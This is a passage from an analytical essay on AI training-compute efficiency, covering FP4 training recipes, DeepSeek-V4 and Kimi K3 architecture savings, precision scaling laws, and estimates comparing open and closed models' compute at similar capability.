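Putting every linear layer in FP4 made training diverge. The recipe that worked had four additional parts, and removing any one of them made the loss worse:

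- The first two and last eight of the model's 62 blocks stayed in BF16, which came to 16 per cent of the linear layers.
- In the step that computes how the weights should change, a transform mixed each group of 16 values before rounding, spreading any outlier over the whole group.
- Weights shared scales in 16 × 16 squares, because the backward pass reads the matrix by columns instead of rows and would otherwise round the same weight differently.
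- Gradients used stochastic rounding, in which 2.2 becomes 2 with a probability of 80 per cent and 3 with a probability of 20 per cent, so that the errors average out.

The NVFP4 loss stayed within 1 per cent of the FP8 loss for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5 per cent above it. Benchmark scores barely differed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58 per cent and the FP8 model 62.62. The NVFP4 model was ahead on the mathematics average, 86.88 to 86.20, and behind on coding, 56.67 to 59.52. Nvidia suspects noise explains the coding gap.

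Another experiment in the same study suggests that a loss gap of 1.5 per cent may not be negligible. Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in NVFP4 and in MXFP4, an older 4-bit format with coarser scales and groups of 32 values. Compared with BF16, the loss was about 1.5 per cent higher with NVFP4 and 2.5 per cent higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36 per cent more tokens, and therefore 36 per cent more FLOP, to close the one-point gap with NVFP4. At the same rate, closing a gap of 1.5 per cent would take nearly 60 per cent more FLOP.

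That has to be weighed against the gain in speed, which is smaller than the peak rates imply. If 16 per cent of the linear layers run in BF16 and the rest in FP4, the layers together run about 1.4 times as fast as in the FP8 version on a GB200, and about 1.75 times as fast on a GB300. These estimates assume equal-sized layers and chips running at peak speed, and the study reports no training times. A developer who needed the same loss might therefore gain nothing on the first chip and little on the second. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures, since the 36 per cent comes from one small model and the benchmark scores show no comparable deficit. Nvidia also found that switching to BF16 for the last phase of training reduces the gap, so a developer could do most of a run in FP4 without the full penalty.

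Later recipes have narrowed the gap with BF16. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) trained models of 340 million to 7 billion parameters and measured a loss about 0.94 per cent above BF16 with Nvidia's recipe and 0.59 per cent above with an improved one. None of this evidence comes from training at the scale of a leading model. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares recipes on medium-sized dense and MoE models and leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs.

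### What DeepSeek-V4 did

Accounts of V4 differ on whether DeepSeek trained its experts in FP4 from the start or only adapted them to FP4 late in training. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, states that the switch to FP4 happened in post-training. DeepSeek used quantization-aware training, which exposes a model to rounding during training so that it can adapt.

At each step the software rounds the experts' 32-bit master weights to FP4, converts them to FP8 and does the multiplication in FP8. The conversion from FP4 to FP8 loses nothing, because FP8's two extra exponent bits can absorb the FP4 scales as long as these don't vary too much within a block. DeepSeek could therefore reuse its FP8 training system unchanged. The files it released fit this account. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, which cites DeepSeek's model card, the base models are in mixed FP8 and only the post-trained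 models have FP4 experts.

FP4 halves the expert data that the chip must hold and read when V4 generates text, including the practice answers it writes during reinforcement learning. It does not raise the peak arithmetic rate, because current chips multiply FP4 by FP8 no faster than FP8 by FP8. DeepSeek estimates that future hardware could make the mixed multiplication a third more efficient. V4 is not an example of 4-bit pre-training, and FP4 did not speed up the multiplications that trained it.

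### A scaling law for precision

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tried to predict how much capability a given number of bits costs. They started from the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which loss falls as parameters N and tokens D increase, and replaced N with a smaller "effective" parameter count:

loss = A × N_eff^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

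The three P's are the numbers of bits used for the weights, the activations, and the keys and values in attention. Each γ measures how sensitive that part of the model is to rounding, and the other constants are also fitted to data. If every γ were 2.5, a value chosen only for illustration, training all three parts in 16 bits would leave 99.5 per cent of the parameters effective, 8 bits would leave 88 per cent, and 4 bits would leave 51 per cent. The FLOP count still depends on the full N, because the chip multiplies every active parameter however coarsely it is rounded. Lower precision therefore makes each operation cost less but also contribute a little less to the model.

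A large drop in effective parameters can raise the loss only slightly, because precision affects only the first term of the formula and most of a well-trained model's loss may come from the other two. Nvidia's gap of 1.5 per cent is therefore compatible with a substantial drop in effective parameters.

Kumar and colleagues fitted the law to 465 training runs. They concluded that the best training precision is mostly independent of the compute budget, and that both standard 16-bit training and pushing precision below 4 bits may be wasteful. Their largest test model had 1.7 billion parameters, and no model was trained on more than 26 billion tokens, less than a five-hundredth of V3's total. They also rounded numbers only in the forward pass. DeepSeek and Nvidia both had to take special care with gradients, which are computed in the backward pass, so the law omits a major source of trouble in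 real FP8 and FP4 training.

Later work has reused the law more than it has tested it. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) keeps the idea of an effective parameter count that levels off as bits are added, and applies it to models with very coarse weights. But Kumar and colleagues point out that rounding only the weights saves no training compute, because the multiplications still run in high precision. The NVFP4 results are more relevant to training. They suggest that γ depends on the recipe, since a better rounding method cut the loss gap by more than a third at the same number of bits. A law fitted to one recipe may therefore make poor predictions for another.

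The law also covers models that are rounded only after training. The damage from rounding grows with the number of training tokens per parameter, so beyond some point further training makes the rounded model worse. This may be why DeepSeek, which trained V4 on more than 32 trillion tokens, adapted the experts to FP4 instead of rounding them at the end.

### From GPU-hours to FLOP

Low precision makes it harder to infer training compute from GPU-hours. V3's pre-training used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP over 2.664 million GPU-hours, an average of about 340 trillion operations per second per chip. The utilization this implies depends on which precision's peak rate is used for comparison.

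Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations a second in BF16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8. The H800 is a version of the H100 that complies with US export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) says the H800 has slower 64-bit arithmetic, which language models don't need, and slower links between chips, at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. The H100's peak rates should therefore apply to the H800 too, and V3's H800s ran at about 35 per cent of the BF16 peak, or 17 per cent of the FP8 peak. Both figures slightly understate the chips' utilization, because 6ND leaves out part of attention and DeepSeek recomputed some intermediate values to save memory.

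The lower percentage is the fairer one for a run that did most of its multiplication in FP8. It also means that V3's chips performed no more operations per hour than they would have in a 16-bit run at 35 per cent of peak. FP8 probably still helped, since the same run in BF16 would have been slower, but DeepSeek gives no timing to show by how much. The gain for the whole run must have been well short of double. If, say, 70 per cent of a BF16 run's time goes on linear layers, doubling their speed makes the run about 1.5 times as fast. Communication limits the gain further, because DeepSeek overlapped the traffic between chips with computation, and faster computation leaves less time for that overlap. Sending tokens to the experts in FP8 but returning the results in BF16 cut that traffic by only a quarter.

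GPU-hours are thus a poor measure of training compute unless the number format and the utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved) are also known. Someone who knew only that V3 took 2.664 million H800 hours and assumed 40 per cent of the BF16 peak would estimate 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is close to the true figure. Assuming 40 per cent of the FP8 peak would also be reasonable, since DeepSeek trained in FP8, but it would give 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the true figure.

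For V3, readers can catch the mistake by checking the estimate against the published parameter and token counts. Closed developers seldom publish either, so outsiders often have to estimate compute from the number of chips and the length of the run. If they assume FP8 for a model that was trained in BF16 at the same utilisation, they double its estimated compute and make the developer look half as efficient as it is.

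## Savings from attention, optimizers and data

Changes to attention, the optimizer and the training data can reduce the number of operations a model needs, whereas low-precision training does not. But the largest savings that open-weight developers report from such changes come when a trained model processes very long texts. These savings make the service considerably cheaper but reduce training compute only a little.

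| Change | What it alters | What it mainly saves |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention | How much the model stores about each earlier token | Memory when generating text |
| Sparse and compressed attention | How much of the earlier text each token reads | FLOP and memory on long texts |
| Kimi Delta Attention | A fixed-size summary replaces the record of earlier tokens | FLOP and memory on long texts |
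| Muon optimizer | How training turns errors into parameter updates | Training FLOP |
| Multi-token prediction | How far ahead the model predicts in training | Training FLOP, and time when generating text |
| Attention residuals, mHC | How layers pass results to later layers | Training FLOP |
| Better data | What the model learns from | Training FLOP |

### Cheaper attention

In ordinary attention, each layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares a token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens to get a set of weights, then adds up the values in proportion to those weights. Many "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. When the model generates text, it caches the old keys and values to avoid recomputing them, and this cache grows with every token.

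Multi-head latent attention shrinks the key-value (KV) cache. DeepSeek introduced it in V2, and *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) describes it as projecting keys and values into a "low-rank latent KV cache". One matrix compresses each token's vector into a short latent vector, which is cached, and other matrices expand it into keys and values for each head. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads of 128 numbers each, so full keys and values would take 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. The latent vector takes 512, plus 64 for the token's position. This cuts the cache's memory use 57-fold but saves almost no training FLOP, because every head still compares every token with all the earlier ones.

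DeepSeek-V3.2 reduced the number of comparisons that full attention makes between tokens. A small component called the lightning indexer scores the relevance of each earlier token using little compute, and full attention then runs only on the highest-scoring tokens. DeepSeek added this mechanism to a model it had already pre-trained with ordinary attention, so it did not save compute on most of V3.2's pre-training.

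V4 merges tokens before selecting them, and interleaves two kinds of layer. In compressed sparse attention, a learned weighted average turns each small group of tokens into one cache entry. The indexer scores these entries in 4-bit arithmetic, and the layer attends only to the highest-scoring ones. Heavily compressed attention merges much larger groups and attends to every resulting entry. Both kinds of layer also attend to a window of uncompressed recent tokens, because recent tokens tend to matter most. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) points out that latent compression makes each entry smaller, while V4 also reduces the number of entries.

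*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that in the smaller V4-Flash, the indexer selects 512 entries in each of 21 layers, and another 20 layers read a cache compressed 128 to 1. With a million tokens of context, each of those 20 layers reads about 7,800 entries instead of a million. The indexer still scans all the merged entries in its own layers, so the work grows with the length of the text, but much more slowly.

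With a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of V3.2's FLOP for each new token and 10 per cent of its cache memory, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. The FLOP figure is in FP8-equivalent operations, so the indexer's 4-bit arithmetic may account for part of the drop. On short texts, V4-Pro needs more compute per token than V3.2 because it has 49 billion active parameters to V3.2's 37 billion, which adds about a third to the parameter work.

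Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which Moonshot uses in Kimi K3, replaces the growing cache with one 128 × 128 matrix per head, as *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains. The matrix works like a lookup table in which a key retrieves a value. For each new token, a head takes four steps:

1. It fades the old contents, multiplying each row of the matrix by its own retention factor.
2. It looks up the value that the faded matrix returns for the new token's key.
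3. It subtracts this from the token's actual value and writes a fraction of the difference, β, into the matrix.
4. It looks up the token's query in the updated matrix to get the output.

new matrix = faded matrix + β × key × (actual value − returned value)

If the faded matrix returns 3 for a key of length 1, the actual value is 5 and β is 0.5, the updated matrix will return 4. The four steps take about 115,000 operations per head, however long the text. An ordinary head of the same width needs about 512 operations for each earlier token, so it becomes more expensive after some 220 tokens and costs over 4,000 times as much at a million. (In training, software processes tokens in chunks, which takes more operations but makes better use of the chips.)

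KDA stores information about earlier text in a matrix of fixed size, which can't hold every detail of a long text. K3 therefore uses KDA in only 69 of its 93 layers and keeps global attention, with latent compression, in the other 24, according to *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026).

### Why pre-training gains less

Developers do most pre-training on fairly short texts, where the part of attention that these designs cut is a small share of the work. Kaplan and colleagues' formula for that part, per token on the forward pass and averaged over a text, is:

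attention work = 2 × layers × text length × heads × head width

Kimi K2 has 61 layers and 64 attention heads. With a head width of 128, a common choice, this comes to about one million operations for each token of text length. K2's active parameters take another 65 billion. The table shows how much K2 could save if this part of attention required no compute.

| Text length in tokens | Attention work compared with parameter work | Largest possible saving |
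|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 6% | 6% |
| 8,000 | 12% | 11% |
| 64,000 | 98% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 15 times | 94% |

According to Neurohive, Moonshot raised K3's context in four stages, from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens during pre-training and from 256,000 to a million in a final "cooldown". Applying the same formula to K3's dimensions suggests that replacing global attention in 69 layers saves about 6 per cent of the FLOP at 8,000 tokens and 31 per cent at 64,000. Neurohive also reports that Moonshot used only a small share of the budget for long texts, so the saving over the whole run was probably closer to 6 per cent than to 31.

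The number of attention heads also affects compute more at long contexts than at short ones. K2 has 64 heads, half as many as V3, and *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) attributes this to the long contexts that agents (models carrying out multi-step tasks) need. Doubling K2's heads to 128 would add about 6 per cent to the FLOP of pre-training on 4,000-token texts, but about 80 per cent to the FLOP for a token at the end of a 128,000-token context.

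Generating text with less compute also reduces training compute during reinforcement learning, when the model writes long practice answers. This hardly mattered for V3, because all of its post-training took 0.2 per cent of the GPU-hours. It matters more for K3, which went through reinforcement learning with contexts of up to a million tokens.

DeepSeek has continued to work mainly on reducing deployment costs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) is largely about compressing the cache further, which it presents as a way to run long-horizon agents more cheaply. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* contrasts this focus with Moonshot's, which also includes scaling up pre-training.

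KDA could also save training FLOP by helping a model learn more from the same computation. In *Kimi Linear*, its report on the design, Moonshot claims that a KDA hybrid outperforms full attention on both short and long texts. *Complex KDA* (2026) offers some outside evidence. It fitted scaling laws to several architectures and found that the advantage of recurrent and hybrid models over the Transformer shrank when small models were trained on far more tokens than is compute-optimal. Developers train released models this way, and K2 was trained on about 475 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 20 for Chinchilla. The decline did not show up clearly in the fitted exponents, though, so it may not persist at larger scale.

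### Muon

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients, which show how each parameter affects the error, into parameter updates. AdamW, the usual optimizer, sets each parameter's step size separately, using running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. Muon computes the update for a whole matrix of parameters at once. The gradient for such a matrix is a combination of independent directions, and typically a few are much stronger than the rest. Muon sets all the strengths to roughly the same value, so the parameters move about as far in the weak directions as in the strong ones.

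Finding the directions exactly would be slow, so DeepSeek-V4 approximates the result in ten rounds of matrix multiplication. Each of the first eight rounds changes a strength s, scaled beforehand to at most 1, to:

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two. It then moves above and below 1 until the last two rounds, which use gentler coefficients, settle it there. The whole procedure runs once per training step, which covers millions of tokens, so it adds little to the FLOP count. Muon also keeps only one running average per parameter, while AdamW keeps two.

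Moonshot made the strongest claim for Muon in February 2025, when *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, the paper on its Moonlight model, reported that Muon needed about half of AdamW's training FLOP to reach the same loss. According to Pandaily's *Kimi Open Source Moonlight*, Moonshot made Muon work at scale by adding weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, and by adjusting the size of the updates. The later *Kimi K2* report cites the Moonlight experiments as showing that Muon "substantially outperforms AdamW" with the same compute, model size and data.

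Other groups found smaller gains. Essential AI reported in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) that Muon needed 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens than AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). They found that the best matrix-based optimizers, a group that includes Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models of 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. If that trend continued, the gain at the size of K2 would be very small, although nobody has published a comparison at that size. A factor of 1.1 to 1.4 seems a safer assumption than two.

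### Predicting further ahead and connecting layers

In multi-token prediction, an extra module learns to predict the token after next, so the model learns more from each position in the text. The module slightly increases the FLOP per training step. DeepSeek-AI reported that the method improved benchmark scores in test models for V3, and V4 keeps it unchanged. A benchmark gain at one model size doesn't convert directly into a factor of training compute saved. Once the model is in use, the module can also speed up generation by drafting tokens for the main model to check.

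Other changes concern residual connections. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector, which carries everything the earlier layers have computed. Hyper-connections give the model several parallel copies of this vector and learn how to mix them:

new state = B × old state + C × layer(A × old state)

A reads the layer's input from the copies, C writes the layer's output back to them, and B mixes the copies. Repeating this mixing at every layer can make training unstable. If B amplified the copies by 10 per cent each time, they would grow about 300-fold over 60 layers. DeepSeek's version in V4, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), prevents this amplification by allowing no negative entries in B and making every row and column add up to 1. DeepSeek describes mHC as a way to strengthen the model with very little added computation.

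In Moonshot's attention residuals, learned weights determine how much each layer draws on each earlier output. Keeping the outputs of all 93 layers of K3 available would take too much memory and traffic between chips, so Moonshot adds them up in blocks of 12, and each layer draws on at most nine sources. Moonshot reports a gain of about 25 per cent in training efficiency for less than 2 per cent extra compute. If that means matching a baseline that had 1.25 times the compute, the net saving is about 18 per cent of FLOP, which would explain very little of a fivefold gap between developers.

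### Better data

Under the 6ND rule, training on a thousand tokens of spam takes as many FLOP as training on a thousand tokens of a good textbook. A developer who filters text better, or writes better text, can get more capability from the same number of FLOP without changing the model.

Moonshot included synthetic text in K2's training data, and tested the effect of having a language model rephrase factual passages. Training on the original text for ten passes gave about 24 per cent accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, while training on ten rephrased versions for a single pass gave about 29 per cent. Both runs processed the same number of passages, so they used about the same training compute.

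The trained model's FLOP count excludes the compute used to produce such text. Generating a trillion tokens with a model of K2's size would take about 6.5 × 10^22 operations, or 2 per cent of the compute used to pre-train K2. A larger model, or one that writes many drafts and discards most of them, would use more.

Gains from data are also hard to express as a compute factor. Researchers usually compare two architectures by their loss on the same held-out text after training on the same data. If the training data also differ, one set may resemble the held-out text more closely, which lowers the loss without a matching rise in capability. Benchmark scores have a similar weakness when the new data resemble the test questions.

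### Kimi K3's factor of 2.5

Moonshot claims that K3 has about 2.5 times the "overall scaling efficiency" of K2. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* describes this as model improvement for a given amount of compute, which could suggest that each FLOP brings 2.5 times as much improvement. Neurohive, summarising the technical report, states more precisely that K3 reaches the same loss on held-out text as K2 with about 2.5 times fewer FLOP. The two readings are very different, because loss in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments fell roughly as compute to the power −0.05, and at that rate 2.5 times the compute lowers the loss by only 4.5 per cent.

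The figure comes from scaling curves, which developers fit to smaller training runs and then extend. If Moonshot's runs for K3 were as small as those in K2's sparsity study, the factor at full size is a long extrapolation. It also covers only pre-training loss, so it excludes any gains from reinforcement learning.

Sources differ on what the factor combines. Moonshot's announcement of K3 lists KDA, attention residuals, a sparser mixture-of-experts design and "refined training and data recipes". The model card on Hugging Face attributes the factor only to the architecture and the sparsity. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* adds infrastructure, including the system that balances experts across chips, but better balancing saves chip-hours, not FLOP. Moonshot's limit on how fast KDA forgets also saves chip-hours rather than FLOP. According to study notes on Hugging Face, it greatly improved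 hardware use without changing the algorithm.

K2 already used Muon and synthetic data, so the factor can include only later refinements of them, such as applying Muon to each attention head separately. If attention residuals contributed a factor of 1.25 and higher sparsity 1.05, the other changes would have to contribute a combined factor of about 1.9. Moonshot's public summaries don't break this down by change, and a large part of it may come from data.

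Nobody outside Moonshot has confirmed the factor. Tim Rots's independent implementation of K3 reproduces the parameter count to within 0.1 per cent, but the version it trains has 20 million parameters, which is far too small to test a claim about scaling.

Even if the factor is right, it compares Moonshot only with itself a year earlier, so it does not show whether Moonshot became more efficient than its rivals. Ho and colleagues estimate a higher rate for the whole field, sixfold a year, but their estimate is very uncertain and includes gains from post-training, so Moonshot did not necessarily fall behind.

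### Why separate gains do not multiply

The published factors may not multiply. If they do, Muon's 2, the 1.25 for attention residuals and the 1.69 from raising K2's sparsity from 8 to 48 give 4.2, close to the factor of five that separates DeepSeek-R1 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after correcting for release dates.

The product is valid only if each change saves the same proportion whether or not the others are present, and changes often overlap. Suppose a model needs 100 units of compute, 40 of them because information from early layers gets lost on the way up. A better residual connection might fix this and cut the total to 60, and so might a different change. Each saves a factor of 1.67, so multiplying them gives a total of 36 units. But a model with both changes would still need about 60, because either one alone already fixes the problem. Attention residuals and mHC are likely to overlap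 like this because both change how layers pass information on.

Gains can also reinforce each other, and a new optimizer may suit one architecture better than another. The only way to measure the combined gain is to train with all the changes together, as Moonshot says it did for K3. The resulting figure is more useful than one obtained by multiplying the separate gains, even though it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

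Both kinds of figure depend on the baseline. Wen and colleagues found that tuning only AdamW's learning rate could make a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast as with a commonly copied recipe. An optimizer tested against that recipe would appear to double efficiency even if it were no better than a well-tuned AdamW. When Moonshot compared two schedules for lowering K3's learning rate, it searched for the best settings for each. It also retuned batch size, learning rate, model shape and tokens per parameter for K3 as a whole. If the K2 curve kept its older settings, some of the factor of 2.5 comes from tuning. Developers also tend to publish the changes that worked in their own tests, and some of those will have worked partly by luck.

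The multiplication also fails for R1, because R1 is built on V3, which DeepSeek trained with AdamW and ordinary residual connections, so neither Muon nor attention residuals contributed. Of the changes in the table at the start of this section, V3 had only latent attention, multi-token prediction and whatever advantage its data gave it. Latent attention saves memory, and multi-token prediction is unlikely to give a large saving. Data is therefore the most plausible source of a large saving among the three, but DeepSeek has published little about V3's training data.

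## Open and closed models compared at similar capability

A compute factor between an open and a closed model is only as reliable as the outside estimate of the closed model's training compute.

The scores and most of the compute figures in the table come from Epoch AI's data on models released up to May 2026. Anyone can check the figures marked "calculated" using published parameter and token counts. For figures marked "estimated", Epoch AI used partial evidence, such as the number of chips or a remark about cost. For those marked "guessed", it had very little evidence.

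| Model | Access | Release | Training FLOP | Basis | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Calculated | 129.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Calculated | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | Open | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | V3's total plus an estimate for later training | 142.2 |
| Kimi K2 (September version) | Open | September 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Calculated | 141.2 |
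| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Estimated | 148.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 (pre-training) | Calculated | – |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 1.0–2.0 × 10^25 | Calculated from assumed token counts | – |
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Estimated from chips and training time | 126.0 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Inferred from benchmark scores | 128.9 |
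| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10^25 | Guessed | 130.0 |
| o1 | Closed | December 2024 | 4 × 10^25 | Guessed | 142.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Estimated from remarks about cost | 142.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | Closed | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | Estimated | 137.7 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Guessed | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Guessed | 150.0 |

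The range for Kimi K3 assumes that Moonshot trained it on at least as many tokens as K2 (15.5 trillion) and no more than DeepSeek used for V4 (about 32 trillion). With 104 billion active parameters, training on each trillion tokens takes 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Moonshot would have had to train K3 on about 61 trillion tokens to use as much compute as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier.

### How outsiders estimate closed models

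Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's training compute from the hardware and the length of the run, and the same kind of evidence exists for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100s for between 90 and 165 days. If the chips achieved 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit throughput, the low ends of these ranges give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the high ends give 5.6 × 10^26. The table's figure of 3.8 × 10^26 is plausible, but it could be about three times the true value.

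Statements about training cost are no more precise. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI derives a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP from this, and the figure in the table is roughly the geometric mean of its endpoints.

OpenAI disclosed too little about GPT-4o for either approach, so Epoch AI estimated its training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve relating training compute to score, using models of known compute. It found the compute at which each curve reaches GPT-4o's score, then took the median across benchmarks. Because methods improve over time, it used only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

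Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out known models in turn and predicting their compute. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, the only mixture-of-experts model in the test, where the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.0 × 10^24. The method probably underestimated GPT-4.5's compute, giving 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixth of the current figure.

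For comparing developers, these errors matter less than the method's assumption that OpenAI needed as much compute for a given score as the developers of the reference models did. The curves for those models put GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, and the two models' ECI scores are 0.2 points apart. If OpenAI had needed only 10^25 FLOP, the estimate would still have been about 3.8 × 10^25, and OpenAI would look less efficient than it was. A ratio between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o therefore mostly compares DeepSeek with the developers of the reference models, and the reference models in the test are all open-weight. Epoch AI's newer table leaves GPT-4o's compute blank.

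The method doesn't work for reasoning models such as o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. This extra computation raises their scores, so the usual relation between training compute and score doesn't hold for them.

The leading closed models of 2026 have no usable training-compute estimates. Informal guesses for the largest closed models exceed 10^27 FLOP, but there is too little evidence behind them to calculate a ratio.

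### Pairs with similar scores

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1, trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, for which a speculative estimate is ten times as much, 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The models are close enough in capability to compare, since the May version of R1 scores only 0.6 ECI points below o1. An earlier edition of the index scored both models lower but also put them within a point of each other.

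The figure for o1 assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and that post-training added little compute, so it is at least as uncertain as the GPT-4o estimate. If that estimate is off by a factor of five, the edge of the error interval, o1's training compute could be as low as 8 × 10^24 FLOP or as high as 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the compute factor could be anywhere from 2 to 50.

Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B gives a similar ratio, 11.5, and the evidence is much firmer because both compute totals follow from published numbers. But both models are open-weight, so this gap is between two open developers and isn't direct evidence about closed ones.

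V3 also scores 4.1 points higher, so the factor of 11.5 may understate its advantage. In the Llama 3.1 family, the 70-billion-parameter model scores 10 points higher on the ECI than the 8-billion one and used 6.6 times the compute. The 405-billion model scores only 3.5 points higher than the 70-billion one and used 4.8 times the compute. At those rates, V3's extra 4.1 points would multiply its advantage by another 2 to 6 times. The uncertainty intervals of the two scores overlap, though, so 11.5 is the safer figure.

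Llama 3.1 405B used a lot of compute for its score, even by 2024 standards. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, also open-weight, scored 129.4 two months later on 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth as much. V3's compute advantage over Qwen2.5 is only a factor of 2.4, though V3 again scores about 4 points higher. Microsoft's Phi-4, a small open-weight model released two weeks before V3, has an ECI of 131.2 on 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a third of V3's compute. Distillation may account for much of small models' performance, but given Phi-4's result, V3's efficiency is still hard to call exceptional, even for the month of its release.

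Closed developers differ from one another as much as open ones do. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet three days before OpenAI released GPT-4.5. By the estimates in the table, Claude was trained with 11.5 times less compute and scored 4.3 points higher, which is almost exactly how V3 compares with Llama 3.1 405B.

Much of the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 probably comes from reasoning, which Claude can do and GPT-4.5 can't. Reasoning has a large effect on these ratios. The first version of R1, from January 2025, scores nearly 7 points above V3, the model DeepSeek built it on, with about 6 per cent more training compute. Comparing that version of R1 with GPT-4.5 would give DeepSeek a factor of about 110, but a fair comparison needs two models of the same kind, and OpenAI already had a reasoning model by then.

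The available compute estimates also skew towards large closed models, because outsiders can seldom estimate the training compute of small ones. The comparisons therefore leave out the closed models most likely to be efficient. OpenAI's o3-mini came out 11 days after R1 and has an ECI of 141.6, against 139.9 for the January version of R1. Epoch AI thinks o3-mini probably used less than 10^25 FLOP, judging by its small size. If so, o3-mini used at most 2.9 times as much compute as R1 and scored slightly higher.

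The same bound, about 10^25 FLOP, applies to o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025 with an ECI of 146.9. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored within half a point of it in December using 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so o4-mini used at most 2.4 times as much. Algorithmic progress over those seven and a half months could easily explain the whole difference. However, OpenAI probably distilled its small models from larger ones, and the bound excludes the compute used to train the larger models.

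### Adjusting for the release date

Most of these ratios still need correcting for differences in release date. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year, a model released L months later should need g^(L/12) times less compute, but estimates of g range from about 3 to about 60.

The estimate that g is about 3 comes from more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023. Over that period, the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a g between 1.8 and 5.3. The estimate covers only pre-training, measured by how well models predict text. It excludes gains from post-training, so it is probably too low for finished models compared on benchmarks.

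Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 6 includes post-training. The range around that estimate is wide partly because they used only 12 Llama models to convert capability into compute. They also tried a more direct method, tracking the least compute any model had used to reach a given score by each date. They considered this method less reliable, and it gave rates from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10.

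The same direct approach gives still higher rates for models released from 2023 to 2025, using scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The median across capability levels is 16 and a weighted average is nearly 60. Single levels range from 2 to about 30,000, which suggests that a few unusual models can determine the result. One objection is that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 used far more compute than necessary, which made later models look too good. Removing both lowered the average from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16, so they aren't the main cause of the high rates. Two other objections are harder to dismiss. Newer models may be more closely tuned to benchmarks, and reasoning models may partly replace training compute with compute during use.

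Using such high rates to judge DeepSeek is also somewhat circular, because a rate estimated largely from efficient open models will make an efficient open model look ordinary. The direct approach needs models whose compute is known, and most of those are open-weight. At several capability levels, the series begins on the release date of V3 or R1.

Even so, progress within a single company can be very fast. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat the company's earlier Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months later with about a tenth of the compute, which is equivalent to a g of 40. Only the newer model reasons before answering, so much of that gain may be a one-off. A g between 4 and 16 seems the most defensible for finished models, but the table below shows the full range. Its last four columns give the compute factor that remains after dividing by g^(L/12), with L rounded to whole months.

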